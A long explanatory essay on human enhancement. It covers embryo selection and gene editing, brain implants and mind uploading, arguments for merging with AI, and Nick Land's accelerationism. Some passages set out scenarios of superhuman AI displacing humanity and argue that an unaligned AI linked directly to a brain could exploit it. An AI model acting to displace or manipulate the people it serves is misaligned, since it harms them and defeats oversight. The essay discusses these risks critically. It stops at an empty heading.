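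A week before the Nucleus announcement, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that its existing service could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was "nascent and unproven" and that doctors should not yet use it. Even if the 7-point estimate is right, it is an average. Siblings often differ by more than that for reasons no score captures, so a family could pay to select the highest-scoring of ten embryos and still have a child who does worse on the test than a child from a randomly chosen embryo would have.

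For disease, the benefit depends on how parents use the scores. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that discarding only the embryos at very high risk achieves little, while choosing the one at lowest risk can cut the relative risk substantially. But halving a 1% risk spares only one child in 200. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a commentary on that paper, concluded that the benefits would be few. According to USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, other researchers compared choosing among ten embryos by score with choosing at random, and found that the reduction in risk was usually very small and highly uncertain.

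None of these gains would make anyone posthuman in Bostrom's sense, because a child with 7 extra IQ points would still be well within the present human range.

### Editing many genes at once

Editing many genes might eventually take people outside that range. Visscher and colleagues modelled what would happen if scientists could change several disease-related variants in one embryo. In their model, genetic and other influences add up to a person's liability to a disease, and the person falls ill if the total passes a threshold. Each edit lowers the embryo's liability slightly. Few people are far above the threshold, so a modest reduction can bring most of those who would have fallen ill below it.

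Ten edits are predicted to lower the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2% and of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%, but the risk of depression only from 15% to 9%. The largest effects come from rare protective variants, because almost every embryo lacks them and could benefit from the edit. Five edits could lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

For a single variant, editing has little advantage over embryo selection. In the model, editing the best-known risk gene for Alzheimer's disease lowers the lifetime risk from 5% to 2.9%, while selecting against the same gene lowers it to 3.2%. Ten edits lower it to below 0.6%, which selection cannot match.

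These predictions depend on knowing which variants cause disease, and scientists know very few for certain. If the two most important of ten heart-disease variants turned out not to cause the disease, the predicted reduction in risk would drop from about 32-fold to under 10-fold. Many variants also affect several traits, so an edit that prevents one disease may promote another. Visscher and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and guess that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. The geneticists Shai Carmi and Kevin Mitchell and the law professor Henry Greely still found this account too optimistic, and argued in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain.

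Laboratory results so far support critics' safety concerns. In September 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli reported in Nature that it had used base editing to change single letters in three genes of fertilised eggs. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* says that in some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the intended edit and development looked normal. In others, large pieces of chromosome went missing, though far less often than with CRISPR, and unplanned changes appeared in some cells but not others. High doses of some editors stopped embryos developing at all. Egli concluded that doctors cannot currently use the method safely. Because even one edit can cause these problems, safely making ten is a long way off.

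Greely also sees very few good uses for editing, although he sees no inherent ethical barrier to it. In an excerpt from his book *CRISPR People* published by Big Think, he argues that embryo selection and the treatment of existing patients can deliver almost all the benefits at lower risk. A parent with one copy of a dominant disease gene passes it to half of the embryos on average, so testing can usually find one without it.

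Choosing a healthy embryo through IVF does not work for every family. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who inherited a mutation that causes polyps and then cancer in the digestive tract, and who had most of her large intestine removed at 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had found one healthy embryo and lost that pregnancy. They gave three affected embryos to Origin Genomics for research and also invested in the company. Greely's argument shows that few couples are in this position, but it offers them little besides more rounds of IVF.

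### The start-ups and the calls for a moratorium

By 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, then started Origin. Tie told NPR that she only wants to help people have healthy children, and that she hopes her safety data will persuade Congress to lift its ban.

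Preventive has raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian parenting site Bibaleze.si, repeats press reports that the company has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no present plans to implant edited embryos and will publish its findings, good or bad, before considering clinical trials.

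Critics doubt that the companies will stop at preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that their real business is improving babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a London biologist who thinks editing may one day help some families, fears that a company in a hurry will make a mistake and set the field back.

In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. Their reasons, given in a statement from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), were too little evidence of safety, few cases in which patients would need heritable editing as other therapies improve, and no global agreement on the ethics. The bodies repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after reports of commercial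 efforts to normalise the practice. Because their members edit genes for a living, it is hard to dismiss these bodies as hostile to the technology.

A moratorium is one of several proposals. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international standards before editing moves towards clinics, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports that Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan think the case for the old prohibition is much weaker if scientists can build in a way to reverse an edit. Reversibility would answer the worry about harming distant descendants, but it would do much less for the first child, who might be ill before anyone saw a reason to reverse the edit.

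### The case for going one generation at a time

Genetic engineering has two advantages over building AI as a way to create more capable beings. It is slow, and it produces human children raised by other humans.

A child conceived through embryo selection at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and turn 30 in 2057, and no one could fairly judge the results of the choice before that last date. If editing of many genes becomes available when Visscher and colleagues suggest, the first people edited this way would be adults in the 2070s. Iterated selection could compress many rounds of breeding into a few years, but the resulting baby would still take as long as any other to grow up. This generation-long delay gives parents, doctors and legislators a chance to see how early cases turn out and to change course.

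The children would also spend that time in families, learning a language from their parents, depending on them for years, going to school with unselected children and living under the same laws. Parents often fail to pass on their values, but humans have long experience of raising children into people others know how to live with. If the children later had children with unedited partners, their edits would become less common in each generation of the family. Someone who wants greater minds but fears losing what humans care about could reasonably prefer this path to any other.

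The case has weaknesses. Slowness delays the discovery of harms, so an edit that raised the risk of dementia at 70 might go unnoticed until the edited person had grandchildren. Iterated selection would make the change much less gradual, since the first children could differ from their parents by as much as many generations of ordinary selection would produce. Being born human does not guarantee that people will keep human values. Visscher and colleagues warn that populations with radically different bodies and minds may come to value very different things. Genetic engineering would also take too long to enhance humans before someone builds superintelligence, unless superintelligence is decades away.

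### Habermas, Sandel and the disability critics

Many objections would remain even if the techniques were perfectly safe. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised one in *The Future of Human Nature*. He held that people can regard their lives as their own only if no one else designed their genes. A child can dispute and later reject her upbringing, but not a genetic edit her parents ordered before she was born. Habermas thought this would damage the equality between people, because the child could never stand in the same relation to her parents. He made an exception for preventing severe illness, because we can assume that the future person would agree to it.

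Defenders of enhancement reply that children have no say in their genes when those are left to chance either. They add that a better memory or stronger health is useful in almost any life, unlike a talent picked to make a violinist. Habermas answered that parents cannot know what a trait will mean in a life they have not seen, and that even a good memory can be a curse to someone who needs to forget. That seems a fair point against confident design, though it would count equally against much of education. His objection also has more force against editing than against selection, because selection does not alter anyone. Parents who select pick one of the children they could have had anyway, and if they had chosen another embryo, this child would not exist.

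Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, was more concerned with the parents. In *The Case Against Perfection* he argued that they should accept children as gifts, and that the wish to master the mystery of birth spoils this attitude even if the child suffers no harm. He also expected solidarity to weaken, because people who think of their talents as luck have more reason to share the rewards with the less fortunate than people who think of them as purchases. Fechtel (2026) makes a related complaint in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accusing today's companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

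Critics usually reply to Sandel that parents already hire tutors and coaches, but he objects to that kind of parenting too. The philosopher Frances Kamm gave a better reply, that parents who use a powerful means may simply want something good for their child, with no desire for mastery as such. Sandel's worry about solidarity is harder to answer, and modelling by Visscher and colleagues gives it some support. They found that editing would increase inequality in disease risk as it spread, and would reduce it only once more than half of the population had edited genomes. Because editing requires IVF, they doubt that most births will ever involve it.

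Disability scholars such as Adrienne Asch argue that parents who reject an embryo over one predicted trait treat that trait as if it were the whole of a possible person, and so express a low opinion of people who live with it. Some also fear that support for disabled people will shrink as their numbers fall. Visscher and colleagues reply that someone can have a negative attitude to a disease without having one to the people who suffer from it. They also point to Cyprus, where screening for the blood disorder beta-thalassaemia reduced the number of cases and left more resources for the remaining patients.

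Support did not shrink in Cyprus, but that was one well-funded programme for one disease, and support could still shrink elsewhere. Unlike Habermas's objection, the objection about the message applies more strongly to selection than to editing. Selection discards the embryo with the unwanted trait, while editing, if it worked, would let that embryo become a child.

All these critics worry about a return of eugenics. Visscher and colleagues accept that a coercive state could use editing for that purpose, and they want any use modelled on clinical genetics, in which patients get information and decide for themselves. This distinguishes embryo screening from forced sterilisation, but it does less to address pressure that doesn't come from governments. Visscher and colleagues concede that countries might feel obliged to allow enhancement for fear that others would outcompete them. Parents could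 feel the same about their neighbours. One of the paper's co-authors, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, has argued elsewhere that parents have a moral obligation to select the child with the best prospects. He does not want the state to enforce it, but such an obligation would still leave parents less free than if selection were merely permitted.

### Supporters who are not transhumanists

Some supporters of these techniques have transhumanist hopes. The physicist Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that future historians would mark it as the moment when "humans seized control of their own evolution as a species". Undark reports that about 100 people attended and the organisers had ties to the rationalists, an online community with a strong interest in AI.

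Hsu's sales pitch is much more conventional. Live Science quotes him on the appeal of a child with three times the usual chance of getting into MIT. Parents who want that are hoping for success within the present human range. The Ezras want only a child who will not inherit a cancer risk. In an international survey that Visscher and colleagues cite, 64% of respondents in India favoured germline editing to raise intelligence, but that does not make them all transhumanists.

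Visscher and colleagues also suggest that doctors could limit editing to rare combinations of protective variants that occur naturally, so that more people became as healthy as the healthiest people now living. They calculate, for example, that about one person in two billion has ten particular variants that protect against Alzheimer's disease, which would mean a handful of people alive today. A parent who wants a healthy child could accept this limit on editing without giving anything up, but a transhumanist would eventually want to go past it.

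## Merging with AI: implants, uploading and dependence

Merging with AI, unlike embryo selection, would change people who are already alive. Many of its supporters hope it will come soon enough to matter in a world with superintelligence.

"Merging" can mean brain-computer interfaces, mind uploading, or growing dependence on AI in daily life. About a hundred people have had implants in trials, nobody has been uploaded, and dependence is already common. These meanings are easy to confuse. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile account from 2026, moves from uploaded minds to students who let chatbots do their homework, as if this were an early stage of uploading.

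### How each kind would work

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons. Software learns which signal patterns accompany which intended movements and converts those patterns into commands for a cursor.

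Arbaugh's implant sends movement signals out of his brain. It adds nothing to his memory or reasoning, and if he asks a chatbot a question, he reads the answer on a screen. Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" is therefore misleading. A merger in the stronger sense would need a device that also sends an AI's output into the brain in a form the brain can use. Cochlear implants already convert sound into signals the brain can use, but nobody knows how to do the same for ideas.

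Mind uploading would start from a brain's structure. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the task into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one under a microscope. Software would trace every neuron and its connections through the images and estimate how strongly each connection acts. A computer would then run the model, connected to a real or simulated body. This method would destroy the brain. The alternative is to replace neurons one at a time with artificial ones while the person stays awake.

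People can become dependent on AI with no new hardware, by handing over more and more of their remembering, writing and deciding until they would struggle without it. OpenAI's Sam Altman counts this as a merge, but Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that someone with a close relationship to a chatbot has not merged with it.

Altman has some philosophical support. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. He always carries it, consults it without effort and trusts its contents, so it does for him what memory does for other people. A chatbot on a phone is just as easy to consult. But Otto wrote the entries himself, whereas a company can change a chatbot overnight, and its users have good reason not to trust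 all its answers.

Evidence about how far dependence has gone is patchy. The Nation cites a study in which more than half of teenagers used AI for schoolwork. Its writer also asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had generated an entire assignment with a chatbot, and two-thirds raised their hands. This is a poor measure of how many students do so, because many of those who raised their hands could have been thinking of the same classmate.

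### Kurzweil's forecast

Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google, has done most to popularise the idea of merging with AI through technology inside the body. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade. He expects that by 2045 people will have increased their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to the cloud, a change he calls the singularity.

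The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, handles language and abstract thought, and the skull limits its size. Kurzweil expects engineers to extend it with remote computers running what his book calls "layers of virtual neurons" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*). Robots the size of molecules would eventually make the connection, entering the brain through its smallest blood vessels, he says in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. He told Science Friday that people could then shift their awareness between the brain and the cloud.

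Kurzweil wants larger minds and longer lives, as other transhumanists do, and expects AI to provide both. He does not present merging with AI as a defence against it. "Computers aren't in competition with us. They're an extension of us," he says in a statement reproduced in EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* (2024).

In September 2026 he still held to his dates, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on the Hungarian site itmania.hu. His confidence comes largely from computing, where performance for a given price has risen exponentially for more than eighty years. Nautilus criticises him for expecting progress to run in a straight line, when the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. His argument also has a gap, because cheaper computing makes it easier to simulate neurons in a data centre but doesn't show how soon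 anyone can put millions of working devices into a living brain without harming it.

### Merging in order to survive

Altman gave a much darker reason for merging in "The Merge", a short essay from 2017 that The WinePress' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Predicts Man And Machine Will 'Merge'* (2025) reprints in full. He thought that superhuman AI was certain to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, he argued, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about one another. If we fail to work out a successful merge, humans may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary tree branch". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.)

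Altman believed that the merge had already begun, since phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He described himself as having become "extremely addicted to the internet" and compared the competition for people's attention to an epidemic. These are odd points to find in an argument for merging, because they suggest that people were losing control to technology.

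Musk made an argument closer to engineering in 2017, a year after founding Neuralink, in long interviews with Tim Urban for the website Wait But Why. He argued that people with smartphones are already partly digital, but communicate with their devices very slowly, by putting rich thoughts into speech or tapping with their thumbs. He expected AI to think far faster. With such a slow connection to it, he argued, humans would end up like house cats, looked after at best by something they cannot understand. A much faster connection would let AI become another layer of each person's mind, above the limbic system, which drives emotion, and the cortex, which reasons. Musk wanted as many people as possible to have this layer, so that no single AI or small group would hold all the power.

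A milder version of the argument doesn't require anyone to die. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that humans will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

All of these arguments differ from the transhumanist argument for a better life. Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman depends on the value of health, understanding and enjoyment to the person who has them, so it would hold even if nobody ever built a powerful AI. The argument from survival would fail without such an AI, and it would be much weaker if researchers solved alignment or governments enforced a halt. But it can persuade people who find the idea of an implant repellent, much as patients accept chemotherapy without wanting it for its own sake.

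The two arguments also differ on refusal. More told the Extropians that they could stay as they were if they preferred. In Altman's essay, people who stay as they are risk becoming the side branch. His argument therefore works only if nearly everyone can merge, because otherwise those left out would face superhuman people as well as superhuman AI. *The Nation* doubts that technology billionaires would give the public access. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that many people would go on living much as before while some would "plug in", which suggests that he no longer thought universal merging was necessary.

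Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) points out that writing of this kind treats the move beyond the human both as a test of survival and as fate. In Altman's defense, he thought only the arrival of superhuman AI was fixed, and he asked for worldwide coordination to improve the outcome. A bigger problem, which Hudson raised in *We're not in the merge* (2017) soon after the essay appeared, is that the plan assumes the machines will want to bring us with them.

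### Implants in late 2026

By October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience are among the companies running these trials. The patients have paralysis and use the devices to control computers, move robotic arms and communicate.

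Some of the best published results come from university teams using older electrodes. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported in Nature that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, could communicate at 62 words a minute. The software got about 24% of the words wrong when using a 125,000-word vocabulary. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues described in the New England Journal of Medicine a man with ALS whose implant recorded from 256 electrodes. It identified 97.5% of his words correctly over more than eight months, and he conversed at about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 160 in ordinary English conversation.

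Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a vein to a spot beside the motor cortex. In a first trial with four patients, published in JAMA Neurology in 2023, Peter Mitchell and colleagues reported that the device caused no deaths or lasting disability over a year. Because the device stays outside the brain tissue, it picks up a much coarser signal than electrodes placed inside the tissue can.

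Most figures on Neuralink's implants come from the company. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, an enthusiasts' site that compiles the company's announcements, reports that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second and that several Neuralink users have reached this range. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and the rate depends on both speed and accuracy. Some users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Several of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery, and the company says that its later fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also claims to have seen no serious adverse events caused by the device.

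In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin LINK, a pivotal trial of its brain implant in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence regulators use to decide whether doctors may use a device routinely. The agency has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and the company did not announce how many people would take part or for how long.

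At the end of 2025, Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. The number of Neuralink participants rose from 21 in January to a little over 30 in November. This is useful progress for medicine, and people who cannot move or speak have a strong reason to accept brain surgery. Healthy people don't, because even a perfect version of today's implant would only give them another way to move a cursor.

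### Merge Labs and interfaces without electrodes

Altman is backing a different approach through Merge Labs, which he co-founded in a personal capacity. Its other founders include the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the laboratory's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and says that brain-computer interfaces will let anyone interact seamlessly with AI.

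Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first round, according to Bloomberg. Press reports valued the company at about $850 million, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, though OpenAI disclosed no terms. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company plans to start with medical uses before moving to consumers and emphasises methods that avoid implants. Infobae reports that the company has not said publicly which medical or commercial products it plans.

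Aflalo and Norman previously worked on ultrasound at the non-profit Forest Neurotech. Ultrasound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and show where blood is flowing, which is a clue to where neurons are active. Bridge Neurotech, another company with roots at Forest, has raised $13.5 million to build a wearable version. The Chinese company Gestala has raised about $84 million and hopes eventually to "read and write" across the whole brain, though its first product is still in development, according to Gestala's *China's BCI Race Accelerates* (2026).

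Ultrasound can cover much more of the brain than electrodes can. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post from another start-up in the field, claims that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. That is enough to steer a cursor, but thoughts are spread much more widely. However, ultrasound tracks blood flow, which takes a second or more to respond to neurons that fire in thousandths of a second, so the images are a delayed and blurred record of what the neurons did. Aleph's milestone, published in June, was a detailed picture of blood vessels through an intact skull, but it did not decode anyone's thoughts.

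Other ideas are at an even earlier stage. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up that wants users to inhale nanoparticles, which a magnetic headset would control. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that the headset displayed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. In November Neuralink received a patent on an interface made of living neurons, which would grow from the brain's surface into the tissue below, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Light would carry signals into these neurons, but the patent is not evidence that the interface works in people.

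### Mapped and simulated brains

Uploading is much further off than better implants. Scientists have mapped the wiring of a few very small brains in full, and tiny pieces of larger ones.

| What researchers mapped | Year published | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Whole brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | about 139,000 neurons | about 50 million |
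| A cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | about 57,000 cells | about 150 million |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 200,000 cells | about 523 million |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly's. A team at Harvard and Google produced 1,400 terabytes of images of the human fragment. At that rate, images of a whole human brain would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

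A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough to recreate a mind. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working simulation in 2024. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. That is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as the same simple device, but the model leaves out hormones, learning and much else that an upload would have to preserve.

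In 2025 a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a much larger simulation, of a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The researchers built it from general data about mouse brains, so it doesn't reproduce any particular mouse's brain. An upload would have to reproduce a particular person's brain, down to the connections that hold their memories, and that would require a scan of that brain however much computing power was available.

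### Is bandwidth the bottleneck?

Musk's argument assumes that humans are held back by a slow connection to their machines. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister suggest that the limit is how fast people themselves process information. They estimated this rate for a range of tasks. A fast typist produces about 10 bits per second, and speech is only slightly faster. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything before a person acts on it. Zheng and Meister conclude that even with a brain implant, Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can carry.

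Bostrom made a related point about input in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eye already sends the brain close to 10 million bits per second, and much of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Sending more data would do little for someone who cannot think any faster.

Musk could reply that typing and speech measure only what people can express through their muscles, and that the thoughts behind them are richer. Zheng and Meister try to answer this by including tasks that require no movement. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, for example, people memorise its state, and even the best take it in at only about 12 bits per second. An implant might still be able to tap something richer than deliberate thought, such as a visual image or a half-formed idea, but there is little sign of this so far. The best Neuralink users have reached the speed of an ordinary person with a mouse,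 which is about the limit Zheng and Meister would expect.

This objection applies less to Kurzweil's plan, because he wants to add brain capacity as well as a faster connection. The added neurons could do their thinking in the cloud and send back only the results. A different worry is how much of that thinking would still belong to the person.

### What would the human part contribute?

If a merged mind were a million times as intelligent as a human one, the biological brain would contribute, very roughly, a millionth of that intelligence. Chess is a small-scale precedent. In the mid-2000s, a human working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone. As programs improved, the human's suggestions became more likely to make the program's moves worse than to improve them. A company choosing between a merged worker and a pure AI would also have to consider whether the human part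 helped, and the pure AI would not have to wait for a brain that works at 10 bits per second.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that by the end of this century the non-biological portion of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. He regards that portion as part of us, so he sees no loss. His view should be less reassuring to people who want to merge with AI so that humans keep some control.

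Musk's picture of the layered mind suggests a better reply. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet much of its work serves limbic drives. The human part of a merged mind could likewise choose the goals while the AI worked out how to achieve them, since choosing a goal doesn't require the skill to achieve it.

This hope is coherent, but it assumes what most needs proving, that the AI would care about the wishes of the brain attached to it. The cortex and limbic system evolved together, and neither can live without the other. An AI could survive without the brain, so it would need some other reason to care. An AI that reliably cared would already be aligned, and people could then benefit from it through a keyboard. If it were not aligned, a high-bandwidth connection would give it direct access to the brain of the person it was supposed to serve. Merging does not make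 an AI trustworthy, though it might still help to spread power among people who each had a trustworthy AI, as Musk wanted.

### Would an upload be the same person?

Uploading seems to avoid these problems, because an uploaded human could run as fast as the hardware allowed. But the philosopher Susan Schneider raises an older objection in *Artificial You* (2019). She argues that an upload might be only a copy, in which case a person who uploaded and let her body die would have killed herself.

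If the scan did no damage, the patient would get up from the table with her memories intact, while a program with the same memories started running on a computer. The two would have different experiences from then on, and she would hardly agree to die just because the program was running well. If the program is not her when she survives the scan, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could make it her. Schneider thinks that people who identify a person with a pattern of information have no good answer to this, since both the patient and the program have the pattern.

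Chalmers replies with gradual replacement. In a 2010 paper on the singularity he imagines a man, Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months nothing biological remains. The argument has two steps:

- Dave survives each monthly replacement, because swapping 1% of a brain for a part that works identically does not end anyone's life.
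- If he survives every one of the hundred replacements, he survives all of them together.

So the uploaded Dave is Dave. There is never a second candidate like the one that caused the trouble in Schneider's case. Chalmers gave the same advice at a 2009 conference in New York. Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010) quotes him as saying, "Gradual uploading is the way to go, neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout."

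The first step depends on whether silicon can support consciousness. Chalmers sees no difference in principle between silicon and neurons, but Schneider thinks the question is open and that each replacement might dim the patient's experience without changing her behaviour. The patient would still tell the doctors that she felt fine, because the new parts would produce the same words. The second step resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing a hundred thousand does.

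Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies to only one way of uploading. He is less worried about the others than Schneider is. At the same conference, he compared rebuilding a dead person from records to waking after sleep. He suggested that each morning might be a little like the start of a new person, and that we have always found that good enough. A sleeper, however, wakes with the same brain. Would-be uploaders disagree about whether that kind of continuity matters or only the survival of memories and character does. The scanning methods that scientists use today all require a dead, sliced brain, and no implant now in trials replaces any neurons.

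## Accelerationism: from Nick Land to e/acc

Musk and Altman wanted people to merge with AI because they expected machines to advance too fast for unaided humans to keep up. Accelerationists welcome rapid progress, and most distrust anyone who offers to steer it. They agree much less about its purpose. Nick Land, the English philosopher who did most to shape the idea, expected progress to destroy humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen expects it to make humanity rich. White supremacists who hope that terrorism will start a race war also call themselves accelerationists, but they use the word for a different idea.

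### Deleuze, Guattari and the Warwick group

Accelerationism began on the French left. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether it might be better to go further into the market, and borrowed a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". They were drawn to the way capitalism breaks up old customs, loyalties and borders, a process they called deterritorialization. They also thought capitalism keeps setting up new limits of its own, a qualification Nick Land later dropped.

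Marx had said something similar in 1848, as Land points out in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. Marx told an audience that he supported free trade because it would push the conflict between workers and owners to an extreme and so hasten the revolution.

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) in 1995. Its members mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, jungle music and the occult, and took a lot of amphetamines. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls their accelerationism the British cousin of Extropianism, the Californian movement around Max More. Both groups loved markets and new technology and expected a sudden leap beyond the human. More wanted living people to make the leap and enjoy it, but Land was never concerned with whether they did.

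### Land on capitalism as an intelligence

Land's *Meltdown*, an essay from the mid-1990s, is a collage of theory and science fiction, and much of it is close to unreadable. Land explained its central claim more plainly in 2017. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. Land argues that capitalism works by positive feedback. Trade pays for industry, industry produces more to trade, and each round speeds up the next. Firms replace paid workers with machines to cut costs, then spend the profits on better machines. In Land's account, nothing in this loop aims at human welfare, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

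He also thinks of the loop as a kind of mind. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. Land went much further and expected markets to "manufacture intelligence". He regards capitalism and AI as a single process, in which humans supply the labour, inventions and demand until machines can supply their own. In *Meltdown* he calls human beings "drag" and writes that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He called everything that holds the process back, from governments to the family, the Human Security System. In another essay, from 1993, he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources, according to Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile based on an interview with him.

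In *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Vincent Lê suggests why Land welcomes this prospect. Lê, who has written a book on Land, thinks Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, our habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around us. Around 1988 Land hoped that a revolt against capitalism would cure people of this narcissism. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do this better, by building a superintelligence that would make human thought look small and accidental. In a later passage of the essay, reprinted by the website Science and Culture, Lê writes that Land finds the prospect of a future without humans "something joyous". Land cares about knowledge of reality, whether or not any humans are left to have it.

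Markets process information that no single person could, but this doesn't show that capitalism has aims of its own or that it could do without people, who still own the firms, do most of the work and buy most of the products. Sufficiently capable AI might change that, which is a good reason to take Land seriously. Whether it would depends on what the machines could do and what people let them own, and both are still open. Land's reason for welcoming the outcome is weaker. He compares it to Copernicus removing the Earth from the centre of the universe, but that didn't require anyone to die.

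Land's record as a forecaster is mixed. *Meltdown* lists dates when history enters a faster phase: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980 and so on up to 2011. Each gap is half as long as the previous one, so the dates converge on 2012. In 1995 he told The Guardian to expect a really big upheaval the following year. He did better on AI. He preferred neural networks, which learn from data, to the hand-written expert systems of the time, and predicted that nobody would be able to foresee their behaviour. Today's language models are neural networks, and their developers only partly understand how they work internally.

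### Noys and the left accelerationists

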